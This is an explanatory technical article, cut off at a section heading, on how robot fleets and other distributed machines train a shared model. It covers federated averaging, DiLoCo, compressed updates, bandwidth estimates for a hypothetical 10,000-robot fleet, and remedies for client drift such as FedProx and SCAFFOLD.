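# Joining many sensors, machines and computers into one learning system: how it is built, protected and governed

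## The parts of a shared learning system

A shared learning system is a group of machines that run copies of one machine-learning model and send back information based on what they record, so that each machine's experience can change the model for all of them. The machines, which may be phones, cars or robots, form a *fleet*. The *shared model* is the single set of numbers that their experience changes. In a robot, the model is a *policy*, which turns camera images, joint positions and often a written instruction into movements.

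The system works as a loop. Each machine senses its surroundings, acts, and keeps part of the record, usually divided into *episodes*. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to success or failure. The machine sends either the record itself or something computed from it to a *coordinator*, the server or organisation that issues the shared model. Training produces a new version of the model, which goes back to the machines and slightly changes how they act.

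*SOP* (2026), a training system from the robot maker AgiBot, shows the loop in a simple form. Each robot stores an episode locally and uploads it when the attempt ends. A program in the cloud trains the policy on batches of these uploads mixed with older human demonstrations, and publishes new weights at short intervals. The robots can fetch the weights within seconds to tens of seconds, but they switch only at a safe point, such as between episodes, so that each episode records a single version of the policy.

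The case for pooling experience is that one robot encounters very little of the world. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning while Deploying* that a fleet meets rare failures and odd objects long before any given robot does. Their fleet of 16 two-armed robots shared one policy across eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea. What a fleet learns can also transfer to other robots of the same type. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a 96-robot run in which success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had contributed no training data. The result is narrow, because all the robots were of one type and the policy did one task.

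*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that planning and learning can tolerate network delay, but a humanoid's joint control can run at a thousand cycles a second and has to stay on the robot, because a late command can make the robot fall. A robot that carries its own copy of the policy can therefore lose its connection for an afternoon and keep working with the last version it received. The 96 robots could not have done this, because their policy ran on cloud servers connected by a dedicated 30-gigabit link, and each robot had to wait for its next actions to arrive.

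### From one training step to federated averaging

A neural network is a long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which hold what the network has learned. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, how quickly the model's error would rise if that weight increased slightly. In a *training step*, a computer runs the model on a small batch of examples, measures the error, calculates the gradient, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error. Training a large model takes many steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number for DeepSeek v3, a language model with 671 billion weights, at about 235,000.

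An *update* is the change to the model's weights computed from one machine's or site's data. After a single training step, it is the gradient times a small factor. After many steps, it is the machine's final weights minus its starting weights. Either way, it has one entry per weight, so without compression it is as large as the model, however little data was used.

Federated averaging is the standard rule for combining updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it for phones, which hold a lot of private data and upload slowly. In round $t$ the coordinator picks a random set of machines, $S_t$, and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$. Machine $k$ runs ordinary training steps on its own $n_k$ examples, arrives at new weights $w_{t+1}^{k}$, and sends those back. The coordinator averages what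 it receives, in proportion to each machine's data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{m_t}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad m_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Suppose three machines with 100, 300 and 600 examples return values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 for one weight. The new value is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.17, which is closer than the plain average of 0.20 to the value from the machine with the most data. The coordinator does the same for every weight in the model, and then the next round begins. The sum includes only the machines in the current round. Early versions of the paper summed over every machine in the population, including those that had sent nothing, and McMahan and colleagues corrected this in an erratum.

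Averaging the weights of separately trained networks is not obviously useful, but it gives the same result as a gradient step on the pooled data if every machine takes part and makes a single step on all its own data. Machine $k$ starts from the shared weights $w_t$ and returns $w_t - \eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is its local gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. If machine $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples in the whole population, the weighted average is $w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$, and the sum in this expression is the gradient over the pooled data.

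Taking one step per round is inefficient because the machines must exchange a full set of weights for each small update, so they take many steps between exchanges. A machine with 600 examples that works through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it reports. McMahan and colleagues found that this local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. However, the equality in the last paragraph no longer holds, and the weights of machines with different data diverge between averages, an error that researchers call client drift.

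The coordinator starts each round by sending everyone the same weights because averaging works better when the models share a starting point. In the same paper, two small networks each learned to recognise handwritten digits from a separate set of 600 images. Averaging their weights produced a network far worse than either when they had started from different random weights, but one with a markedly lower error on the full training set than the better of the two when they had started from the same ones.

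### Where the data sits and who issues the model

Federated averaging is one way to organise the loop, but for robots it has so far been less common than other methods. Three arrangements cover most of the systems people build.

| | Where the data sits | Where the computing happens | Who issues the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central pooling | With the coordinator, after upload | In the coordinator's data centre | The coordinator |
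| Federated learning | With each data holder | Training at the holders, averaging at the coordinator | The coordinator |
| Decentralised training | With the participants, or in a common store they all read | On computers with several owners | An organiser, the participants by agreement, or no single party |

All three robot systems described above use central pooling. It is the simplest method to run, and engineers can look at the raw record when something goes wrong. However, one organisation then holds everything the fleet has recorded.

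Federated learning removes the coordinator's free access to the data but leaves it most of its other powers. The coordinator still chooses the model, picks the participants and decides when a version is good enough to release. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the most widely used definition, in which raw data stays where it is and participants send only narrow updates meant for immediate averaging. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a looser definition based on the holder's control over the data, wherever it is stored.

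Decentralised training is the hardest to define, because people use the term for different things. In the peer-to-peer form, each machine trains on its own data and averages its weights with those of a few neighbours. The system therefore has many copies of the model that gradually converge, rather than a single current version. As Avent and colleagues observe, somebody still has to choose the model and its training settings, and fix it when it goes wrong. A central authority often takes on these tasks.

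The other form comes from language models, where participants mainly pool computing power. Their computers train alone for a long stretch and then synchronise, as in federated averaging. By Epoch AI's account, contributors to INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, trained for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging results. The organisers approved each participant. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model seven times as large, trained over ordinary internet connections with nobody vetting who joined. *Agora* (2026) splits the model itself among consumer devices, so no participant ever holds the complete weights, and there may be nobody who can be said to issue the model.

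Training spread across distant sites can still be centralised. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large firms that spread one run over several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet with no central point of control. A firm that links ten of its own data centres still owns them all and can decide alone to stop the run.

### Millions of phones, dozens of institutions

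Federated learning comes in two sizes that have little in common beyond the averaging. It was first used on phones. Google has used it for next-word prediction in its keyboard, and Apple for its own keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri". Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude for these systems: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a total running time of one to ten days. Phones take part only when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, and 5% or more of those that start a round drop out of it. The coordinator does not address phones by individual identifiers, and each phone will probably contribute to a task only once.

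Hospitals, banks and drug companies are at the other end. They would all gain from a common model but may not hand over their records. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the number of participants at as few as two, but more often dozens or hundreds. The European Union data-protection briefing *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of brain tumours, where no single location had enough data to train on and pooling through federated learning solved the problem. These institutions are nearly always online, and each holds much more data than a phone. The coordinator knows each by name and can expect it back in the next round.

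A robot fleet fits neither description well. Like phones, its robots can number in the thousands and go offline, run low on battery or break. But its operator knows every robot by serial number and sees the same ones day after day, as a hospital consortium does with its members. Anyone applying results from either setting to robots needs to take some care.

### What cameras and motors change

The most visible difference is the amount of data, since a robot produces far more than a phone does in recording a day of its owner's typing. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each input to the policy consisted of three colour images, 224 pixels on a side, totalling 0.45 megabytes. An episode of packaging a phone had about 3,500 such inputs, or 1.58 gigabytes, and a robot finished an episode roughly every four minutes. These figures are for uncompressed images. Video coding would shrink them considerably,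 but the images were also far coarser than those a modern camera takes.

The data may also be about people other than the device's owner. The private data that McMahan and colleagues had in mind was mostly the phone owner's own, such as messages, photographs and passwords, and Daly and colleagues note that users can choose whether their phones take part in training. But a robot in a corridor records whoever walks past, and those people own neither the robot nor the premises and have no setting to opt out. Keeping the data on the device also reassures them less when the device belongs to the company doing the training.

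Phones also have the advantage that their data often comes with the right answer attached. For example, the word a person actually typed is the one the model should have predicted. A robot's episode has no such label, so someone or something has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. In the 96-robot run, human operators labelled the episodes and reset the scene between attempts.

The most important difference is that a policy affects its own training data. When a robot makes a mistake, it moves something and changes what its cameras record next, whereas a photo classifier's mistake leaves the photo unchanged. In *SOP*, the robots run policy $k$ to produce dataset $k$, and training on that dataset produces policy $k+1$, which will in turn produce different data. Small errors accumulate over a long task and carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered. The usual remedy is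 to record what happens under the current policy, which is a good reason to run the loop at all. However, these recordings omit situations the policy avoids. If a new version learns to avoid steep ramps, the fleet stops recording them, and the later data won't show that most of them were safe.

### An imagined fleet of 10,000 robots

A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 delivery robots illustrates these trade-offs. The robots work eight hours a day on customers' premises in several countries. Each has cameras and motors, and all of them run the same policy, which has 3 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, each copy takes up 6 gigabytes, and so does an uncompressed update.

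The fleet works 80,000 robot-hours a day. The 96-robot run logged 660 robot-hours in total, which this fleet would match in about four minutes with every robot at work. The fleet therefore produces plenty of experience, but this does not ensure that the experience can be moved, that its quality can be judged, or that its use will be permitted. We cannot tell from the assumptions alone which of the three arrangements would serve best.

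If the robots recorded at the rate of the phone-packaging task, four episodes, or about a quarter of an hour's work, would produce more data than a full update contains. That favors training on the robot and sending only the result, but the policy may be too large to train there. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that practical federated systems could reliably train only models with millions of weights, and that the memory and processing power of phones had become the main obstacle. The imagined policy is hundreds or thousands of times larger than those models. A robot able to run it has better hardware than a phone, but training a network takes several times as much memory as running it, and the robot also has to make deliveries.

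## Choosing what the machines send, and how often

An engineer can compare the sizes and rates of recordings and updates before building anything. The 96-robot run of October 2026 is a useful starting point because its engineers published the size of each message and the capacity of the link.

### What 96 robots sent

Each robot in *Learning from Fleet Experience* sent two kinds of message. During an attempt, it sent its current camera images to the cloud, 0.45 megabytes at a time. The much smaller reply held 16 joint and gripper commands for each of the next 30 moments, and replies used about 1.88 kilobytes a second per robot.

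The other message was the finished episode, which the robot kept on site until an operator had labelled it and then sent as a single record of about 1.58 gigabytes. The fleet finished 24 episodes a minute, which comes to about 5 gigabits a second, a sixth of what the dedicated 30-gigabit link could carry. More than 99% of transfers finished within two minutes, and a robot took about four minutes to produce its next episode, so recordings did not pile up.

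The link was sufficient partly because the robots shrank their images before sending them. The head camera recorded 400 by 640 pixels and each wrist camera 1,056 by 1,280, so one uncompressed input at full resolution would be 8.9 megabytes, about 20 times what the robots sent. Recordings at that resolution would have needed around 100 gigabits a second, more than three times the link's capacity. If a later model needs finer detail, the small images won't contain it.

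### The same budget for 10,000 robots

One episode of 1.58 gigabytes every four minutes is 6.6 megabytes, or 53 megabits, a second for each working robot. In eight hours, a robot in the imagined fleet would produce 190 gigabytes, and 10,000 of them would produce 1.9 petabytes (1.9 million gigabytes) a day. If they all worked at the same hours, they would need 530 gigabits a second in total, or nearly 18 links like the one in the 96-robot run. That link served a single building, whereas the fleet's robots are scattered over customers' premises and use whatever connection is available there.

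The alternative is to train on the robot and send the update. A full 16-bit update is 6 gigabytes, which equals about 15 minutes of recording. Suppose a robot records $r$ bytes a second, an update takes up $U$ bytes, and the robot works for a time $T$ between exchanges. Sending the recordings costs $rT$ bytes, while the update costs $U$ bytes however long the robot has worked. The update is therefore the smaller of the two when

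$$T > \frac{U}{r} = \frac{6\ \text{GB}}{6.6\ \text{MB/s}} \approx 15\ \text{minutes}$$

A robot that sent an update every minute would send about 15 times as much data as it recorded, while a single update at the end of the day would be about a thirtieth of the recorded data. Sending updates therefore uses less data than sending the recordings only if the updates are more than about 15 minutes apart. This threshold rises to half an hour if the robot also has to download new weights at every exchange and a centrally trained fleet would download them only rarely.

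More frequent exchange is not always better, even where bandwidth does not limit it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports a trial with 16 robots in which new weights were put into use every 100, 500 or 1,500 training steps. The policies succeeded in 75.0%, 86.7% and 80.0% of attempts, respectively. With 120 attempts per setting, the gap between the last two could be chance, but the shortest interval did look worse. The paper suggests that too little experience had accumulated under each version of the policy.

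### What changes the sum

Video compression makes the biggest difference. The 53 megabits a second is for uncompressed images, and successive frames from a robot's camera are mostly alike. Suppose, for illustration, that compression shrinks them fifty-fold. A full day's recording then falls from 190 gigabytes to 3.8, which is less than one full update, and the break-even interval rises from 15 minutes to nearly 13 working hours. Training on the robot would then no longer save bandwidth, even with one exchange a day. An engineer would first have to check that the policy learns as well from compressed images, because compression discards fine detail that the policy may need to control a gripper.

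The fleet can also send fewer episodes. If it uploads one in ten, the break-even interval grows tenfold, to two and a half hours for uncompressed images. Sometimes part of an episode is enough. The training method in the 96-robot run used at most 90 frames from a failed attempt, about 41 megabytes of images, although the robot uploaded the whole record. But someone must decide what to discard before knowing what a later model will need. If the fleet keeps only its failures, the data will also misrepresent how often it fails.

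Engineers can shrink model updates by using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they attach to a model and train while leaving the original weights fixed. If the adapter has 1% as many weights as the imagined policy, an update is 60 megabytes instead of 6 gigabytes, and the break-even interval against uncompressed images drops to nine seconds. An adapter can make only a limited range of changes to the model, so it suits a fleet adjusting a capable policy better than one training a policy from scratch.

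### The cost of training on the robot

A robot that sends updates needs memory and computing power to produce them, as well as bandwidth to send them. Adam, the usual method of training large networks, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. At four bytes per number, the weights and both averages of the imagined policy take up 3 billion × 3 × 4 bytes = 36 gigabytes, compared with 6 gigabytes to run it. Training also needs memory for the gradients and the intermediate results of each layer. Each training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on the same example.

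In a data centre, robots can share the processors that carry this load. The 96-robot run used 48 processors, one for every two robots, to both run and train the policy, and when one robot paused, the others could use the free capacity. If the robots did their own training, each would need a processor with enough memory for the whole job, and most of these processors would spend much of the day idle or controlling the robot. A robot could train while it charges overnight, so that the work doesn't drain its battery. Adapters also reduce the memory needed, because Adam then keeps averages only for the adapter's weights, and these add less than half a gigabyte to the 6 gigabytes of the fixed model.

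### Training for longer between exchanges

The most effective way to cut traffic is to exchange less often. In ordinary distributed training, computers exchange gradients after every step. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site take many steps alone, as in federated averaging, but combines the results differently.

Suppose $M$ sites start a round from the shared weights $w_t$, and site $k$ arrives at $w_{t+1}^{k}$ after, say, 100 steps. DiLoCo averages the distances that the sites have moved and treats the result as though it were a gradient:

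$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left(w_t - w_{t+1}^{k}\right)$$

It then takes an *outer step* with momentum, which means that part of the previous movement carries over into the next:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + \Delta_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\left(\Delta_t + \mu v_{t+1}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ sets how much of $v$ carries over from one round to the next, and $\alpha$ is the outer step size. With $\mu = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the new weights are the plain average of the sites' weights, which is federated averaging with equal shares. With $\mu = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, if the sites move the same way round after round, $v$ builds up to ten times $\Delta$, and the shared model moves four times as far as the average site did. If the sites' movements reverse from one round to the next, they mostly cancel.

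Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how this affects model quality. They trained language models of 35 million to 10 billion weights, using one, two, four or eight copies of each and synchronising every 30 steps. They recorded the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. All methods trained on the same amount of text. The table gives the change in loss relative to ordinary distributed training.

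| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger, though with four copies it did not shrink between 2.4 and 10 billion weights. The study's two largest models, with 4 and 10 billion weights, used settings predicted from the smaller ones, so better tuning might have improved their results.

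The negative figures hide part of the harm that splitting the work does to the model. DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication between sites, also beat ordinary training at every size, so the outer momentum improves the model by itself. Compared with a single copy, eight copies raised the loss of the 2.4-billion-weight model by about 1.5%.

The saving in bandwidth is much larger than these penalties. In a simulation of the 10-billion-weight model, Charles and colleagues estimated that ordinary training needs 105 gigabits a second between sites to spend half its time computing. Synchronising every 100 steps cut this to 1.4 gigabits a second, and every 300 steps to 0.5. They also found that the best outer step size depends on the number of copies and the interval between exchanges, but hardly on the size of the model, so engineers can tune it on a small model.

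### Making each update smaller

Using fewer bits for each number reduces the data sent even further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) cut each entry of an update to four bits, one for the sign and three for the size, so an entry can take only a few widely spaced values. Each site rounds its update just before sending it. The receiver adds the updates at full precision to keep further rounding errors from building up in the sum. For the imagined fleet, this shrinks an update from 6 gigabytes to 1.5.

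Four bits appears to be close to the limit of simple rounding. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a 2-billion-weight model in which going from 16 bits to four raised the loss by 0.09%, while two bits raised it by 32% and one bit by 83%. The loss may understate the harm from using four bits. The model's average score on tests with images fell from 36.6 to 34.4, mostly because of a single test, while its average on text barely changed. Anyone compressing updates to a policy that works from cameras should therefore measure its success at the task as well as its loss.

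*Sparse* updates leave most entries out. A machine might send only the largest 1% of the changes, together with their positions so that the coordinator knows which weights they belong to. In a model with 3 billion weights, that is 30 million entries. Each takes four bytes for its position and two for its value, so the update comes to 180 megabytes. This is about 33 times smaller than the full update, rather than 100 times, because the positions take up space too.

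Small changes may never reach the coordinator. Suppose one weight should fall by 0.001 in every round, but the machine sends only changes of 0.01 or more. Without a correction, the coordinator never receives the change. With *error feedback*, the machine keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next update, so after ten rounds the accumulated change reaches 0.01 and is sent. The same method works for rounding errors. The machine must store the leftovers, which for the imagined policy take another 6 gigabytes at 16 bits. It must also report again, because a robot's leftovers are lost if it never does, and may no longer suit the model if it returns after a month.

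Douillard and colleagues compared sparse updates with low-precision updates in a model with 500 million weights. Cutting the precision to four bits did no visible harm, but setting part of each update to zero made the model significantly worse, especially when they chose the entries at random. Their result favours trying lower precision before sparse updates, but it does not settle how well sparse updates work when error feedback adds the missing parts to later updates.

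These methods move the break-even interval as follows. The last column uses the assumed fifty-fold video compression.

| What the robot sends | Size | Break-even against uncompressed images | Break-even against compressed video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update, 16 bits | 6 GB | 15 minutes | 13 hours |
| Full update, 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
| Largest 1% of entries, with positions | 180 MB | 27 seconds | 23 minutes |
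| Adapter with 1% as many weights | 60 MB | 9 seconds | 8 minutes |

### Sending the model in pieces while training continues

The original DiLoCo sends nothing for 100 steps, then sends the whole model at once while every site waits. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into *fragments* of a few layers each and sends them at different steps. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, it sends the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. This lowers the peak bandwidth but leaves the total traffic unchanged. A 24-layer model split into three-layer fragments needs an eighth of the peak bandwidth required to send the whole model at once.

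The sites keep training every layer in the meantime. Another research group had proposed freezing the layers not due for the next exchange, but Douillard and colleagues found that this raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.21.

Sites also don't have to wait for the average. A site can send its fragment and start the next training step immediately. When the average comes back one or more steps later, the site applies the outer step to the old shared version of that fragment and blends the result with what it has learned in the meantime. In the 500-million-weight model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, and Douillard and colleagues recommend staying within five. Sending can therefore take as long as a few training steps. Slow links are more likely to keep up when the model is large, because each step takes longer.

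Douillard and colleagues tested the whole combination on a 1-billion-weight language model trained on 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Ordinary training exchanged 441 terabytes between the sites, and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.10 terabytes, about 400 times less. This is the saving expected from exchanging once in 100 steps and sending four bits instead of 16. The loss was 2.66, against 2.67 for ordinary training. They estimated that training over a link of 1 gigabit a second would take 0.88 hours instead of 109. With ten times as much text, the losses were equal, and each method did better on some of the three question-answering tests. These runs used two copies of the model, and both took part in every exchange.

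### Carrying on when a site fails

The sites in Streaming DiLoCo rarely exchange data but still wait for one another, so one broken machine can delay the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a version from April 2026 in which the sites don't have to wait. Each site, or *learner*, trains at its own pace and reports its progress after every step. A central program, the *syncer*, holds the shared weights and takes the outer steps.

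When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the *quorum*, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one. The syncer then allows a short grace period for others to join, collects the fragment from those that have reported, and combines their changes. After the outer step, it sends the new fragment to every learner it can reach, and each learner overwrites its own copy. A learner that was briefly away catches up through the normal exchanges, but after a long absence it copies the weights from a healthy learner.

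The grace period fits into time that would otherwise go unused. Suppose a training step takes five seconds and the system allows two steps, or ten seconds, for an exchange. If the quorum takes three seconds to gather and the exchange takes four, three seconds are left over, and the syncer can use most of them to wait for late learners. Each learner's contribution is weighted by the number of tokens it has processed since its last exchange, multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that processed half as many tokens in the same number of steps counts a quarter as much.

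The grace period matters because some learners lag behind others. In an experiment with two generations of chips, the slowest of eight learners trailed the fastest by 18%, and the researchers added a further 10% of variation.

| Rule | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace period | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
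| Quorum of one, with grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace period, the syncer usually updated the shared model from one learner at a time. No chip was ever idle, but the model was much worse.

For their main result, the researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so that one breaks about every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can restart on only its healthy chips. To test the effect on model quality, the researchers used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 5 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, removing and returning parts of the system to match the simulation. The model scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for ordinary training with the same failures.

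The experiment used only about a thousand real chips, and the simulation generated failures at random at a fixed rate. Real failures often come in groups, when a power supply or software fault disables many machines at once. Every learner depends on the syncer, which ran on ordinary processors that the researchers chose for their stability.

The same researchers also ran a real test, training a 12-billion-weight model with eight learners across the United States. It ran at about the speed of a version with all the learners in one data centre, while ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The researchers call the comparison with ordinary training somewhat contrived, since nobody would attempt it at large scale without first arranging better links.

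### From eight data centres to 10,000 robots

All of these results come from training models on text and still images at a few sites, each with many fast chips. The largest number of learners was 16, and the 2-billion-weight model was already slightly worse with 16 than with eight. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula in which the loss grows with the number of copies, $M$, as $M^{0.0116}$. With 10,000 copies, the formula gives a loss about 11% higher than with one, the same increase it gives for cutting the model to a third of its size. The formula was fitted to results from only one to eight copies, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that the increase could stop being negligible.

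The links differ just as much. Decoupled DiLoCo sends one of 24 fragments after every training step. For the imagined policy at four bits, a fragment is 63 megabytes, which a robot would need 25 seconds to send over an uplink of 20 megabits a second. The robot would have to exchange far less often than the data centres did. It could easily do so once a night, since a full four-bit update takes ten minutes over that uplink, and the whole fleet would send 15 terabytes instead of 1.9 petabytes. However, Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps, and a robot that took one step a second would take nearly 29,000 in an eight-hour night.

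The case for not waiting for every robot carries over well to larger fleets. The 96 robots worked at very different speeds, finishing between 45 and 222 episodes each. When the engineers replayed the logs as if every policy update had to wait for one episode from each robot, the fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes. Most of the loss came from ordinary pauses and differences in speed, not from faults. A fleet of 10,000 will always have some robots charging, stuck or switched off, so updates that needed all of them would hardly ever happen.

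A layout with few learners would be closer to the evidence. The robots could upload selected, compressed episodes to a data centre in their own region, and eight such centres could train together using DiLoCo. Each centre would serve 1,250 robots and receive about 1.3 gigabits a second when all of them were working, assuming fifty-fold video compression. The robots would need no training hardware, and the recordings could stay in the region where they were made, though the operator would still hold them.

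Even this layout differs from the experiments in the data each site would learn from. Charles and colleagues gave each copy an equal share of the same body of text, so every site learned from much the same material. A centre serving hospitals in one country would learn from different material than a centre serving warehouses in another, and the recordings from each centre's robots would also change with each new policy. None of the DiLoCo results above shows how these differences and changes affect the average.

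## Combining updates from machines that differ, fail or cheat

When machines learn from different data, averaging their weights can produce a model that is wrong for the fleet as a whole, even if every machine is honest and every update arrives. In practice, some updates arrive late, some come from robots with misaligned cameras, and a few may come from attackers. Rules that filter out bad updates can also discard what an unusual but honest machine has learned.

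### Two machines with different optima

Suppose a model has a single weight, $w$, and two machines train it. Machine A's loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is lowest at 0. Machine B's is $\tfrac32(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. Their combined loss is lowest at 7.5, closer to B's optimum because B's loss rises three times as steeply from its minimum.

The gradient is $w$ for A and $3(w-10)$ for B. With a step size of 0.1, each local step cuts A's distance from 0 by 10% and B's distance from 10 by 30%. If both start a round from $w$ and take $H$ steps, A ends at $0.9^H w$ and B at $10-0.7^H(10-w)$. The average stops changing when it equals the $w$ they started from, which happens at

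$$w = \frac{10\,(1-0.7^H)}{2-0.9^H-0.7^H}$$

With one step per round this is 7.5, the right answer. With ten steps it is about 5.99, and with very many it is 5, halfway between the two machines' own answers.

Starting from 5.99, A moves the weight to 2.09 and B moves it to 9.89, so their average is 5.99 again. The shared weight has stopped changing, so training looks finished. The error arises because B gets close to its own optimum within the round and can barely move further, so the steepness of its loss has little effect on the average.

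This problem is called client drift. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) prove in *SCAFFOLD* that it persists even when every machine takes part and computes exact gradients, so recruiting more machines does not remove it. Smaller steps reduce it. With a step size of 0.01 and ten local steps, the example settles at 7.33, but each round closes only 18% of the remaining distance, compared with 81% before, so the fleet needs many more exchanges.

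### Four remedies and what they cost

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, adds a penalty for moving away from the weights that the coordinator sent. Machine $k$ minimises

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is its own loss and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B train for as long as they like, $\mu=1$ moves the resting point from 5 to 6, and $\mu=10$ moves it to 7.17. However, the stronger penalty also slows learning: a round closes 62% of the remaining distance with $\mu=1$ and 16% with $\mu=10$. Li and colleagues report that FedProx raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average in their most varied settings.

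SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each step. Machine $k$ keeps a vector $c_k$, an estimate of its own gradient near the shared model, and receives $c$, the average of these estimates over all machines. Its local step becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\bigl(g_k(w) - c_k + c\bigr)$$

At $w=7.5$, A's gradient is 7.5 and B's is −7.5, so the average is zero. The corrections subtract these gradients, so A's step follows $w-7.5$ and B's follows $3(w-10)+7.5$. Both are zero at 7.5, so the machines can take any number of local steps without drifting apart. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal correction as the one that sends every machine to the same optimum.

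Each machine must store $c_k$ between rounds, and messages double in size in both directions. For the imagined policy at 16 bits, the robot must store another 6 gigabytes, and each message grows by 6 gigabytes. Like the leftovers in error feedback, a stored correction helps only if the machine reports again before the correction goes out of date. Moving a robot to new premises can also make its $c_k$ misleading.

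A third approach changes only what the coordinator does. Like DiLoCo, it treats the average movement as a gradient and passes it to an optimiser, such as Adam in FedAdam. This puts no extra load on the robots, and Daly and colleagues report that adaptive optimisers on the server significantly improve results on language tasks. These optimisers do not remove drift by themselves, because at 5.99 the movements of A and B cancel and the optimiser receives a gradient of zero. They help indirectly by letting the machines take small steps. If A and B use a step size of 0.01 and the coordinator multiplies their average movement by 4.5, the model settles at 7.33 and still closes 81% of the distance in each round. A model with billions of weights is harder to tune, since no single multiplier suits every weight.

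The last remedy is to let machines use different models. A could keep 0 and B could keep 10, and both would fit perfectly, but there would be no sensible model to install on a third machine. Engineers therefore usually share some layers and let each machine keep its own version of the rest. Another option is to train one model for each group of similar machines. *FedDRMan* (Pal, Roy and colleagues, 2026), for example, groups robots whose updates are compatible. Each group's policy must be tested and released separately, so an operator with ten groups has ten policies to manage.

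### Results with robot policies

Robots ought to be a hard case because their tasks, bodies and surroundings all vary (*ForgeVLA*, 2026). Duan, Xie and colleagues measured how much this variation matters for policies about the size of the imagined fleet's (*An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning...*, 2026). They took three pretrained policies and divided 40 simulated manipulation tasks among eight sites, with no task shared between sites. Each site took 250 local steps per round.

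| Policy | Weights | Success with central pooling | Success with federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3.2 billion | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | 96.75% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 90.0% | 75.25% |

The result for π0.5 is encouraging, though it slightly overstates federated learning's performance, because each federated score is the best from several rounds. Duan and colleagues attribute the differences between policies to the strength of the pretraining. A policy that already works fairly well at every site needs to change less during training, so it has less opportunity to drift.

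Neither FedProx nor FedAdam did better than averaging over the same number of rounds. What the sites trained and exchanged mattered more. Using an adapter cut the message for π0.5 from 7.24 gigabytes to 0.24 without reducing its success rate, but the same change lowered SmolVLA's success rate from 75.25% to 55.25%. Sharing only part of the policy helped where pretraining was weak, but it left no usable global model.

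Central pooling still performed better on real robot arms at two and three sites. All the arms were the same inexpensive model, but their calibration differed, so the same command moved them slightly differently. Simulation had not captured this. The imagined fleet of 10,000 nominally identical robots would have the same problem on a larger scale, because the robots would wear differently.

An older and smaller test shows how much averaging can lower performance without strong pretraining. In *FedVLA* (2025), a simulated arm succeeded in 65.0% of attempts at four household tasks after central training, 51.7% after plain averaging, and 63.3% with a method built for varied tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only 30 to 80 recorded episodes. Research on the subject is young, and Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues introduced what they call the first benchmark for federated robot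 manipulation in *FLAME* (2025).

### Late and missing machines

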